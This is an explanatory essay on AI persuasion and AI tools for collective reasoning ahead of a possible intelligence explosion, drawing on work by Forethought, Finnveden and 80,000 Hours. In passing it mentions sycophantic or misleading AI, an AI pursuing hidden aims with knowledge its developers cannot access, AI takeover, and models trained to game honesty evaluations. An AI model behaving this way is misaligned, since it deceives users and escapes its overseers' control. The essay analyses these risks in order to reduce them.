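# AI persuasion and AI tools for collective reasoning in preparation for an intelligence explosion

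## What an intelligence explosion would demand of public reasoning

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most research, including research on AI itself, and technological progress becomes many times faster. Nobody knows whether one will happen. Many researchers who expect one worry chiefly about whether humans would keep control of the AI systems. A smaller literature examines another problem, which is that voters, officials and company heads would have to work out what is true and decide what to do about it far more quickly than they do now. AI could help them by providing forecasts, fact-checks and advice, but it could also make their judgments worse if people use it to argue for falsehoods more skilfully than any human can.

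*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed account of this difficulty. Its central claim is that AI able to speed up research could drive "a century in a decade", meaning as much technological progress in ten years or fewer as in the last hundred. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2100 at better than even, and think there is a good chance that it will start in the next ten years.

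### Why research might speed up so much

The argument rests on the difference between the growth rates of AI and human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends increase the number of AI workers the world could run at that level of ability about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by roughly 4 per cent a year. As long as AI systems can do only a small part of a scientist's job, this difference has little effect on the growth of total research effort. It starts to matter once AI systems together can do about as much research as all human researchers together, because the fast-growing part is then a large share of the total.

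Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work, and people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard model from growth economics and find that a century of progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold rise in total research effort over the ten years, close to one doubling a year. In their conservative scenario, AI matches human researchers just as training runs stop getting bigger, and the other trends also slow down. Research effort still grows about fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade.

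One objection is that research also needs experiments, which take equipment and time, and some of them, such as drug trials, can't be rushed. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. But the 10,000-fold figure is an assumption, and if some experiments cannot go faster, no amount of extra thinking makes up for them. Their better reply is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly while particle physics and drug development lag. That seems right about the average, but the resulting century of progress would contain more software and theory and, at least at first, fewer things that somebody has to build or test on patients.

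MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a software feedback loop, in which AI systems find better algorithms, which yield better AI systems, and so on with no new hardware. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, and this continues through many doublings. For example, the first generation of AI researchers might double the performance of the next, but if the second managed only a factor of 1.5, the burst would end almost immediately. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an accelerating loop a roughly even chance. Their estimate of a century's progress in a decade does not depend on it, since their conservative scenario leaves it out.

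The best models of early 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, matched human experts on self-contained machine-learning problems with a time limit of up to about four hours, and the length of the tasks that models could usually complete was doubling roughly every seven months. Newer models do more. Such results are weak evidence of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because the test problems are well defined and give quick feedback, whereas working researchers have to choose a direction, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for a result. MacAskill and Moorhouse treated a self-sustaining loop as something that might happen later. They also suggested that governments and companies agree in advance on a marker for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Without an agreed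 marker, a run of modest advances might never produce a consensus that anything serious was going on.

### The compressed century

To convey the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test the first atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty countries become independent in a single year as the European empires dissolve, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929.

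If the century from 1925 to 2025 were compressed into ten years, the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days in October 1962, would fall in late 1928 and last 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who argued against launching a nuclear torpedo from his submarine, would have less than an hour to persuade his captain. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and far riskier course.

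Faster technological change is a problem because other things, above all human beings, do not speed up with it. If every process in history sped up equally, people would live through the same events in less time, and the faster pace would not matter. A second and arguably better version of the thought experiment therefore spreads the same technological change over the original hundred years, but has everybody awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of the normal time. In that time people would have to follow the news, learn what a transistor or a hydrogen bomb is, argue about it and govern. Institutions have a similar problem because many of them run on fixed schedules. A term of office, for example, does not get shorter when laboratories become more productive.

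The missile crisis fits the argument less exactly than it first appears to. Its length depended on how long it took ships to move, messages to arrive and officials to meet, so faster invention would not by itself have shortened it to 31 hours. Faster invention would more plausibly make such decisions more frequent and less familiar. In the compressed century, more than one nuclear close call occurs in an average year, and the leaders who face them have known about nuclear weapons for only a short time.

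The decisions that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect from an intelligence explosion are stranger than those of 1962. The most important concern what they call grand challenges, developments whose handling could shape the long-run future and would be hard to undo. People might have to judge whether AI systems are about to escape human control, whether a small group is using AI to seize a country, what (if anything) humanity owes to digital beings that may or may not be conscious, and who may claim resources in space. Societies usually learn to handle new things by trial and error over about the length of a human life, which would be too slow in a decade like this one. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help a good deal, but people would still have to decide whether to believe the advice.

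### Collective epistemics and epistemic disruption

The research agendas built on this picture use the term collective epistemics for how a society finds out, checks and spreads what is true. The term covers laboratories, newspapers, official statistics, courts, search engines and conversations at work. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden, divides the subject into finding new facts, doing research, making forecasts and spreading information. Advanced AI would change all of these at once, because it can both produce knowledge and communicate it. A society could have excellent AI-made research and still reason badly if decision-makers never hear of the results or have no grounds for trusting them.

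Epistemic disruption is the name that MacAskill and Moorhouse give to the large effects, good and bad, of advanced AI on how individuals and societies reason. They list four harms:

- Super-persuasion: AI gives anyone the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers, available for any claim, however false.
- Stubbornness against persuasion: people who know that such systems exist stop responding to arguments altogether, including good ones.
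- Viral ideologies: AI helps people to search for bundles of ideas that spread well, whether or not they are true.
- Ignoring new crucial considerations: AI-driven research turns up an important truth, and society fails to act on it.

Defences against super-persuasion can increase stubbornness, which makes the problem harder than the familiar one of misinformation. A population that learned to distrust every AI-made argument would be fairly safe from manipulation, but it would also reject correct warnings when it most needed them. Efforts to help must therefore make people more selective in what they believe, which general advice to be sceptical does not do.

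MacAskill and Moorhouse set three benefits against the harms. AI could check facts and arguments quickly enough to add context while a claim is still spreading. It could forecast more accurately than the best human forecasters and build a public track record by which people could judge it. It could also offer what they call augmented wisdom, meaning advice on policy, ethics and strategy that improves on unaided human judgement.

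They expect the net effect to be positive, partly because they assume that users in a competitive market will prefer honest and reliable AI models, so developers will have to supply them. Their argument depends heavily on this assumption, which is open to doubt because people also enjoy hearing that they are right. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, count sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, among the unintended harms. They too think that AI could improve public reasoning to an unprecedented degree, but conclude that it will not do so by default.

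Yang and colleagues also list dangers that don't require deliberate persuasion. One, which they call cognitive offloading, is that people may hand over so much of their thinking to AI that their own abilities decline. Another is that the range of ideas in circulation may narrow as people learn from AI output and AI systems learn from text written by people and other AI systems. Both can happen without propaganda or false statements, so even an accurate and popular reasoning tool could make them worse.

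### Where the agendas came from

Researchers worried about AI persuasion before they proposed tools for collective reasoning. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) speculated that AI would gradually get better at changing minds and that defences would also improve, leaving collective reasoning somewhat worse off but not ruined. The AI researcher Beth Barnes published a post on the risks from AI persuasion in December 2021. Finnveden turned to practical work in *Project ideas*, a long list of things people could build or study, many of which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. In an August 2024 piece for Forethought, he grouped such work under the heading "AI for epistemics". Part of this work aims to make AI systems better at finding the truth, relative to their other abilities, and part aims to ensure that people trust what AI systems find about as much as it deserves. MacAskill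 and Moorhouse then included it in a general programme of preparation for an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), published that December, described five specific technologies for collective epistemics, and Forethought added more sketches in January 2026. The paper by Yang and colleagues has thirty authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several psychologists and political scientists who run persuasion experiments. Their involvement is a change for the field, which in its first years consisted largely of blog posts about AI systems that did not exist yet.

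People who accept most of this picture still disagree about what to do. Advocates of early tool-building want forecasting, fact-checking and deliberation tools in wide use before an intelligence explosion starts, because some of the hardest decisions may come before more advanced AI can help with them. Pessimists about persuasion expect AI to damage public argument so badly and so soon that the tools will arrive too late or nobody will trust them. Sceptics of a special effort suspect that ordinary commercial progress will produce better tools anyway, and that anything a small group builds today will be obsolete by the time it is needed.

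## The case for building AI reasoning tools early

Advocates of early tool-building rely on five claims:

1. People will make decisions during an intelligence explosion that have very large effects and are hard to reverse.
2. Human judgement will not speed up along with technology.
3. AI can improve that judgement soon enough to matter.
4. AI will disrupt public reasoning before anyone has a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to manage the disruption. The work therefore can't wait.
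5. The tools and habits that people adopt early will shape the ones that come later.

Irreversibility is easiest to show for decisions about who holds power. If a small group used AI to take over a country, nobody could later use a more capable AI to restore the old balance of power, because the group would control that AI too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a milder example, the last major agreement on outer space, which stayed effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years. A later government could undo many other decisions made in such a period, such as those on taxes or product safety. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to build reasoning tools early only if the tools help with the limited set of decisions that are hard to undo.

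The speed of human thought and fixed terms of office are hard to change, but organisations cause some delays themselves. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, civil servants in the United States and Britain who worked on sensitive matters in early 2025 could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. Governments can shorten such delays by changing their purchasing rules and training staff, but only if they start before they need the help.

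It is less certain whether AI can improve judgement soon enough. In a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Carl Shulman argued that progress is possible even on murky questions about politics or foreign affairs, because some people already answer them better than others. AI also makes reasoning easier to study. Finnveden notes in his Forethought piece that researchers can control exactly what information a model has seen, so they can repeat an experiment on which ways of reasoning lead to true answers.

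Neither point settles the timing. Finnveden wrote in his earlier *Project ideas* that AI might become able to analyse a problem either before or after it gains the capabilities that cause it. Even a working technology can take years to become a useful product. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* gives the example of mRNA vaccines. Researchers had proved the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. The example is imperfect because nobody could have made a vaccine for a virus that did not exist yet, but more work on other mRNA vaccines might have shortened the wait.

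A sceptic can accept all this and still prefer to wait, because a superintelligence might repair public reasoning better than anyone can now. Similarly, a chemist gains little by searching for drugs by hand this year if AI will soon discover them far faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems, including nanotechnology, can wait, but they make exceptions where a problem arrives before AI can help with it, where the chance to act closes first, and where early work changes who gets AI help or how good it is. They expect epistemic disruption to arrive early, because AI that can interfere with a society's reasoning may well exist before AI that can competently govern the interference.

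They give little support for that order, but Finnveden gives a reason for it. It is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded somebody than whether it has persuaded them of something true. Developers train AI most easily on what they can measure, so persuasion would tend to improve first.

### Unforced errors

Finnveden thinks better reasoning would matter so much because most catastrophe would come from "unforced errors", avoidable outcomes that hardly anybody in power wants. He argues that the vast majority of powerful people do not want AI systems to take control, but that many of them underestimate the chance that it will happen. His own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. He also thinks that few powerful people want human extinction, and he strongly suspects that the rest could stop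 those few from causing it.

The estimate is a personal one, and it assumes that people already have accurate beliefs. It doesn't cover how far any tool would move them towards such beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of takeover is 10 per cent and that accurate beliefs would cut it to 4. If a set of tools took decision-makers a tenth of the way there, and the benefit grew in proportion, the risk would fall to 9.4 per cent. That would be an excellent result for a small field, though far short of halving the risk. The benefit might also not be proportional. Perhaps nothing changes until enough leaders are worried enough to slow down together, in which case modest tools would either achieve nothing or be just enough to bring about a slowdown.

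The estimate also depends on Finnveden's view that leaders are too relaxed. Someone who thinks leaders already exaggerate the danger would expect better calibration to make them less cautious. So the estimated size of the benefit isn't neutral evidence for people who disagree about the risk, though this is not an objection to better reasoning itself.

Finnveden also expects AI to help with moral questions, which matter because some of the lasting decisions, such as what people owe digital beings, are moral. AI could help people picture what a principle would lead to in practice, predict which ways of deliberating will go wrong, and show when a moral disagreement comes from different beliefs about the facts.

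### Why early choices may last

Even if better reasoning is very valuable, early work on it would be pointless if a society would end up with the same tools and habits anyway. The case for starting early therefore needs some path dependence, meaning that where a society ends up depends on where it started. Finnveden considers his arguments for path dependence less solid than his arguments that reasoning matters. He first points out that political pressure and self-interest already distort people's beliefs, even where good evidence is available. Those pressures will not go away automatically as AI improves.

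He also thinks that both good and bad reasoning reinforce themselves. People who can tell careful sources from careless ones will pick better sources and improve with practice, while others may settle on a bad source and learn from it to distrust the good ones. A later Forethought article on how AI could change public reasoning gives the Scientific Revolution as an example of good reasoning reinforcing itself. Its examples of bad reasoning doing so are cults that make members cut off doubting relatives, and Scientology, which treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. AI may add more feedback loops. Companies train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. Early systems also shape what users expect from an AI, which affects what kind of AI developers can sell later.

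However, societies have often corrected themselves. Keeping a population misinformed takes many willing helpers, and people who notice a deception lose trust and find other ways to check. The Forethought article answers that AI labour could replace the helpers, and that AI changes what people read and hear much faster than they adapt. It concedes in a note that this may apply more to reasoning getting extremely bad than to its getting extremely good. Correction could also speed up, since people who want accurate information can automate their checking too. The historical examples show that societies can correct themselves, but not whether AI would help deception or correction more.

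Finnveden has another argument for starting early, which he calls the veil of ignorance, after the idea that people choose fairer rules when they do not know how the rules will affect them. Most people think their own beliefs are true, so they expect a reliable new method to agree with them and are happy to support it. Once they learn it contradicts them, they may oppose it. For example, two political parties might both welcome an AI system that forecasts the effects of tax cuts, but one may turn against it after seeing its first forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning to power. The United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling all of them, but once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share.

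The argument is good but limited, and it is in tension with another part of the programme. Advocates also want AI systems to earn trust through a public track record, but each answer a system publishes on a disputed question shows some people that it contradicts their view. Getting rival parties to commit to a method, and to rules for judging it, before it is used on anything they care about could reduce this problem. This would help less where a new method resembles one that people already distrust.

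Early choices may also affect who gets AI advice. Finnveden can equally imagine the leading AI projects working steadily on forecasting and strategic analysis and sharing the results with other institutions, or using their systems almost entirely for technical research. If the advice becomes powerful enough, he thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get it at about the same time, so that each can check the others. As an example, Shulman told 80,000 Hours that officials who ask ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI, would have reason to doubt an answer that favours the company. A second, independent adviser would help them judge that answer.

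Equal access is unlikely to happen by itself. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that, once AI does more of the research and development, anyone willing to devote enough computing power will be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly. If so, the companies and governments with the most computing power could have excellent private advice well before an opposition party or a newspaper does.

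### Finnveden's three goals

Finnveden turns these considerations into three goals. One is good norms for AI that does original research rather than reporting what others have found. He wants as little censorship of its results as possible, and openness about how the AI reached them. He also proposes a non-partisan government agency that would either use AI to inform decisions or check that other AI systems in government are truth-seeking.

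He would also like as many people as possible to have a technically capable institution they trust to check an AI's methods. Groups with different politics might all inspect one central system, or each might train its own and compare answers. Agreement would be reassuring only if the systems were fairly independent, because models trained on the same text can share the same mistakes.

Another goal is to set good norms for how AI systems communicate with people, including when they answer everyday questions. Developers would publish the principles that govern what their systems tell people. Independent evaluators would report what share of a system's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and whether it contradicts itself across audiences. They could also compare its answers to pairs of questions that differ only in their political or commercial implications, to see whether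 its tone changes or its answers suddenly become vague.

His most interesting test asks users questions about a subject after they have talked with an AI system about it. If they do systematically worse on those questions, the system may be misleading them. This test could catch an AI that misleads by leaving things out, even if every sentence it produces is true.

Finnveden would also consider some laws, such as a ban on paying a developer to make its AI speak well of the payer. He is warier of a law against blatant falsehoods. Such a law could do good if judges applied it reasonably and set a high bar for violations, but whoever enforces it could also use it as a weapon.

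The remaining goal is for AI's epistemic capabilities, its abilities to find and convey the truth, to outpace its other capabilities, particularly the dangerous ones. This is a case of differential development, which means speeding up protective or useful technologies relative to dangerous ones. Finnveden makes three comparisons:

- Asymmetric persuasion: how much better an AI is at persuading people of true claims than of claims in general.
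- Understanding against building: how useful AI is for forecasting, policy, strategy and philosophy, compared with coding, robotics and other technical work.
- Aligned capabilities: how much of an AI's knowledge its developers can use for their purposes, compared with how much the AI could use for its own.

An AI trained to predict share prices might develop powerful ways of thinking about the world, but its developer would see only the predicted prices. If the AI had aims of its own, it could pursue them using knowledge that nobody else could access. Even an AI without such aims would help more with goals that are easy to measure, such as building a product, than with goals that are hard to measure, such as judging whether the product will cause a disaster.

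The comparison between understanding and building can guide people's work only if they can speed up one without the other. Finnveden thinks they can, because the two tend to require different methods. Builders usually get quicker feedback and can use more exact mathematics, and their problems are more self-contained and less political. These differences also suggest that understanding will fall behind by default, since a programmer can test a program today, but nobody can check a twenty-year forecast for twenty years. He suspects, but isn't confident, that faster understanding would be safer.

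80,000 Hours warns that work on AI forecasting might also improve AI planning, one of the abilities an AI would need to disempower people. Fact-checking looks safer in this respect, so the case for building AI reasoning tools early is stronger for some tools than for others.

### From seeing a danger to acting on it

Accurate beliefs do not produce action by themselves. Two countries may both see that a race to build AI is dangerous and still race, because neither trusts the other to stop. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, therefore places reasoning tools within a three-step sequence in which people identify the challenges and the strategies that might meet them, then coordinate on those strategies, then implement them. Forecasting and fact-checking help with the first step. Tools for negotiating and for verifying treaties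 help with the second, and applications aimed at a particular danger, such as automated research on AI safety or screening for pandemic viruses, help with the third.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that bringing an important application forward by months might be enough, though they don't claim that anyone could do so by decades. When AI is improving quickly, even a small speedup can change the order in which capabilities arrive. For example, a way of verifying limits on AI development would be far more useful a few months before the first very dangerous system than a few months after it. They add that a group can usually build a helpful tool without anyone else's agreement, while delaying a harmful technology often requires broad consent.

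They therefore recommend that perhaps 30 per cent of people in the existential-risk field, which works on dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, focus on such applications now. By the time the applications are a big deal, they think it could easily make sense for more than half to do so. They argue that AI will do a growing share of all important work, so people who help to direct it can influence far more labour than their own. They also think that the area is under-explored, and that people can work on it in parallel instead of competing for a few opportunities to influence politics.

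Both figures are judgements rather than calculations, and they cover the whole sequence. The 30 per cent includes people who automate safety research, so the share of the field working on forecasting and fact-checking would be smaller. 80,000 Hours considers only tools for reasoning and coordination, and would like perhaps a few hundred more people to work on them. It considers the area immature, with few concrete jobs and real uncertainty about which work will be useful, though it accepts that Forethought may be right to be more optimistic. For reasoning tools, 80,000 Hours' smaller number seems the better guide at present, because extra people add little until somebody knows which tools are worth building, and commercial developers may build some of them anyway.

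### Unforeseen problems and concentrated power

Specific preparations, such as stockpiling masks for a pandemic, are only possible for dangers that someone has thought of. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many of the challenges and ideas of the century after 1925 were nowhere near foreseeable, even to someone trying hard to predict them. They find better decision-making attractive because it would help with such surprises as well as with the dangers already on their list. But nobody can test this benefit beforehand. A forecasting system with an excellent record on elections and prices might do worst on the strange questions for which people would need it most.

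Rose Hadshar (2026) makes a more specific argument about the concentration of power in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*. She notes that control of information has often mattered in coups and in the decline of democracies, and asks what would happen if "everyone correctly understands their own interests". A leader who wanted to weaken democracy would then find it hard to win a referendum or a legislative majority to do so, unless the change really did benefit most people. Courts and legislatures would also be readier to resist, because they respond to public opinion.

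Universal understanding is unrealistic, but Hadshar thinks that much of the benefit would come even if few people used the tools. Journalists who used AI to investigate public records could expose a plot even if their readers didn't use such tools, and a good adviser could restrain a few key decision-makers. People can also build these tools without waiting for new laws, so the approach might still work if governments and AI companies proved unhelpful.

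Hadshar describes her piece as a half-hour note that deliberately gives only the favourable case. She acknowledges that an executive may be strong enough to ignore public opinion altogether, or may collude with powerful private interests. AI could make the first problem worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and a loyal automated army would remove that dependence. An informed public is therefore a better safeguard before such an army exists than afterwards, which is one of the stronger reasons to build the tools early.

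Narrow adoption can also help people who would misuse the tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power. A few conspirators would be more dangerous if they could accurately forecast how a legislature, the courts and the army would react.

### Ignorance or interest

Much of the case so far assumes that leaders make bad decisions because they believe false things. Many people who study or practise politics would say that leaders often understand the situation well enough and choose what suits them. Rob Wiblin raised this objection when he interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours. He gave the example of some Democrats who were sceptical about getting COVID-19 vaccines out very quickly in 2020, while they were running against President Trump, and suggested that they might have asked AI advisers how to slow the vaccine down.

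The example was a response to Shulman's account of the pandemic as a case where honest advice would have served leaders' selfish interests. He put the damage from COVID-19 at more than ten trillion dollars and argued that much of it hurt the people in charge. Local officials in Wuhan may have played down the first cases to protect their careers, but the national leadership had strong reasons to want the truth, and an AI reading mixed reports from lower-level officials could have told them how bad things might get. Trump wanted a vaccine before the election, and an adviser concerned only with his re-election could have listed the causes of delay, such as the slow approval of trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

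Shulman also argued that trusted advice can change what is in a leader's interest. In 2020 a politician risked more blame for buying large quantities of an unproven vaccine that then failed than for buying too little. Suppose instead that everybody could consult the same trusted AI and knew that it recommended the purchase. A leader who followed the advice could point to it if the vaccine failed, and one who ignored it would look much worse. This is the best reply to the objection because it applies even to leaders who care only about themselves, but it requires voters to trust roughly the same AI.

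People's interests also influence what they believe. Finnveden thinks that people often choose the truth when somebody presents the choice clearly enough. When the evidence is unclear, they can believe what suits them and still think of themselves as honest, and clearer evidence makes this somewhat harder. A reader who commented on the Forethought article was less hopeful and suggested that getting people to want accuracy may be most of the task. People who feel threatened tend to retreat into loyalty to their group, and an intelligence explosion would give them many reasons to feel threatened.

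80,000 Hours guesses that genuinely malicious people are not that common, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or from failing to find a solution that harms everyone less. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that when leaders go to war instead of settling on less harmful terms, it is often because they struggle to share information or make commitments the other side can rely on. Forecasts would do little to make commitments more reliable. For that, countries would need something closer to the verification tools in Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's sequence.

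The AI race is a hard case of this kind. Finnveden worries about races in which the participants think the gap between winning and losing is about as large as the gap between losing and an AI takeover. He expects a state that saw a significant chance of takeover to stop its own companies from racing. He is less sure about races between states, though fairly optimistic if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at 20 per cent or more. That condition is demanding, and even if it were met, each state would have to believe the others would stop too.

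The objection holds where a leader's interests conflict with everyone else's. A company head might expect to keep much of the profit from a reckless project while the whole world shares the danger, and a president might knowingly seek to stay in office for life. Better advice would make either of them more effective. In such cases, the tools have to reach the people who can refuse to go along, such as legislators, judges, journalists and employees. Those people need advice nearly as good as the leader's while their refusal can still affect the outcome.

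## Which tools the agendas recommend

The people who could restrain a reckless leader will get good AI advice only if somebody builds the tools to supply it. Proposals for such tools have become more specific. In January 2024, Finnveden named two favourite projects: an organisation that would use AI to investigate important questions, and a campaign for laws against harmful persuasion. By early 2026, proposals included mock-ups of the tools' interfaces. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) covers nineteen technologies in five groups. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026) lists eight projects people could set up now, roughly in order of how excited its writers are about them.

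| Agenda | What to build first | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, for Forethought (2024) | Tests of AI forecasting, systems that write and settle forecasting questions, and experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth | Good tests and data should stay useful for longer, and may convince AI companies and governments to invest |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) | No ranked list, but AI for fact-checking, forecasting and advice, with quicker access for officials | Better decisions help with many challenges, including unforeseen ones |
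| Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, for Forethought (2025) | Data for automating AI safety research, or forecasting systems; also tools for fact-checking, negotiation, treaty verification and philosophy | A protective tool may have to arrive before the danger it addresses |
| Design sketches, Forethought (2026) | Small versions of many tools, such as a citation checker or a guard against angry emails | Users with an urgent need will put up with an imperfect product |
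| Concrete projects, Forethought (2026) | Independent evaluation of AI character, then AI for big-picture strategy; for public reasoning, an AI chief of staff and reliability tracking | AI character affects most other problems, and public track records would discourage misleading claims |

Forethought published all five agendas, and some of the same people wrote or commented on several of them, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among five independent groups would. They differ about whom to help. Finnveden most wants to help AI companies and governments, because he expects them to have the most powerful AI first and to make the most important decisions with it. The 2026 proposals put more weight on changing what public figures can do without consequences. Even so, tools for public reasoning come only fifth among the eight concrete projects. The evaluation project at the top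 would, however, test how honestly AI systems reason, among other things.

### Where a claim comes from

Suppose the head of an AI company sends a memo to an official in a government's AI office. He writes that a rival laboratory has automated its research, and he asks her to recommend looser rules for his company so that it can keep up. She has two days to respond. The claim may be true, but he also gains if she believes it.

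She could start with provenance tracing, one of the tools Forethought sketches. She taps the sentence about automated research and sees a tree of the sources behind it, or a one-screen summary of why the claim seems reliable or contested. To build the tree, the system splits documents into single claims and labels each as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It follows citations backwards and estimates links that authors left implicit. It then scores each source, with lower scores for conflicts of interest and for groups of sources that only cite each other. A public database would store the results, and people could endorse or dispute each link. If the memo cites three news reports, the tree might show that all three rest on one anonymous post. The claim could still be true, but the official would have only one source for it.

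If the system traces each link in a chain of sources correctly 95 per cent of the time, it will get a whole five-link chain right only about 77 per cent of the time. Forethought mentions this problem, and adds that the full system is hard to start because it makes most sense at a large scale. A first version could do one part of the job, such as splitting text into labelled claims, or cover a single collection such as Wikipedia. Answers from AI models are difficult to trace unless the model looked up documents to write them. Forethought proposes giving untraceable answers little trust, which would also give developers a reason to make them traceable.

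Rhetoric highlighting marks misleading wording in the memo. The official sees faint underlining beneath minor problems and a different colour for each kind of manipulation. She can hover over a passage for a one-line explanation or click for the evidence. The system picks out explicit and implied claims, retrieves the relevant passages of cited works, and runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to find insinuation, selective quotation, misused statistics and similar faults. It shows only faults that are serious and clear enough to be worth her attention. It might mark the words "automated its research", because the original post stated only that AI agents now run most of the laboratory's experiments.

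Forethought's cost estimate assumes five calls to a model per sentence, each using 1,000 tokens, the word fragments a model processes. Checking an hour's reading, or about 30 pages of 20 sentences each, would take three million tokens and cost at least a dollar, and perhaps hundreds, at late-2025 prices. Few people would pay that to check everything they read. On the same assumptions, checking the two-page memo would cost between about seven cents and perhaps twenty dollars, which is trivial for a decision like this one. The first products could be a button that checks whether a cited paper supports a sentence, and a plug-in that warns writers about their ambiguous phrases. The plug-in seems easier to sell, since careful writers already want to find their mistakes before somebody else does.

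The official also needs to know how far to trust the company's head. Reliability tracking would rate the head's factual claims, predictions and promises separately, and add a health warning if the ratings were poor. The system would collect his past public statements, take a dated sample and have a language model compare each claim with primary sources, each prediction with what happened and each promise with what he did. It might find that he is usually right about his own products but usually wrong about competitors, a difference that his general reputation would hide.

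Vague claims are harder to score. Forethought's best guess is that they should be scored by averaging over their plausible meanings, with more weight on the likelier ones. But this could reward vagueness. A forecaster who predicts that AI will "transform research soon" would get partial credit almost whatever happened, while one who names a month could score zero. Forethought does suggest safeguards against related tricks, such as recording who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones.

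Rating one person might cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, but many readers could share the cost. Lawsuits are a more serious obstacle, and so are people with bad ratings, who might attack the tool or even build rivals to it. Forethought therefore proposes publishing the method in full. It suggests first automating the assessment of single statements, and improving the method until engaged readers find it highly reliable. Early customers could be people who follow technology commentators closely, or investors who trade on company announcements.

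### An adviser the official can check

The official will probably use an AI assistant to read all this, and hers is made by the company whose head wrote the memo. Epistemic virtue evaluations are public tests of whether an AI system reasons and communicates honestly. She would see the results as a ranking of the major systems, although Forethought expects journalists and other influential people to use it more than the general public will.

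One of the tests resembles Finnveden's paired questions. In one version of a case, the assistant's maker accuses a rival, and in the other, the rival accuses the assistant's maker. If the assistant is consistently more sceptical in the second version, it is biased towards its maker. A similar test for sycophancy varies what the user seems to believe. Other tests would compare the system's stated probabilities with what happened, and penalise hedging that obscures what an answer claims. Forethought also proposes a "pedantic mode", in which a model avoids even ambiguously misleading statements. To test it, evaluators would list every claim a careful reader could attribute to the answer, then check each against sources.

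A first version needs only one of these tests in a few subjects. Developers might train their models to do well on the test without making them more honest, so Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time. The independent evaluator at the top of Forethought's list of concrete projects would go further and compare a model's behaviour with its developer's published principles, including in long conversations and in situations with several AI agents. This would be harder to game than a fixed set of questions, and it would let an outsider show that a developer had broken its own rules.

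Once the official has an adviser she has some reason to trust, she can turn to the decision itself. "Angels-on-the-shoulder" is Forethought's name for AI tools that help people make decisions they would still endorse later. The most useful to her is deep briefing. The system asks what she has to decide and what matters to her, searches her email and other files for background, and looks for similar past cases. It then identifies who has a stake in the outcome, generates options and looks for their weak points. She receives a short brief with the main options and a level of confidence beside each point. She can expand any part or rerun the analysis under another assumption, such as that the rival's AI agents still need human direction.

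This is easiest for models in standard situations, where standard advice is enough. The official's situation is unusual, and some of what she knows about it, such as what her minister will accept, may not be written down. A first version could prepare a team's meetings from its shared documents and messages. Another could help people choose a second-hand car, a decision many people face in similar forms.

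Guardian angels would watch for mistakes as she worked. They would check her messages, documents and calendar, and look for signs that she was tired or in a hurry. Depending on the risk, they would do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning. If she began forwarding the memo to the minister at midnight with the word "confirmed", they might suggest that a colleague read it first. A simple first version could be a plug-in that catches angry emails. Forethought also proposes an AI coach that asks probing questions and lets the user do most of the talking. It admits that people with fixed beliefs, including some decision-makers in governments and AI laboratories, may be among the least likely to use one. Its remaining two angels are feeds of content that people would still be glad to have read weeks later, and courses that fit each learner.

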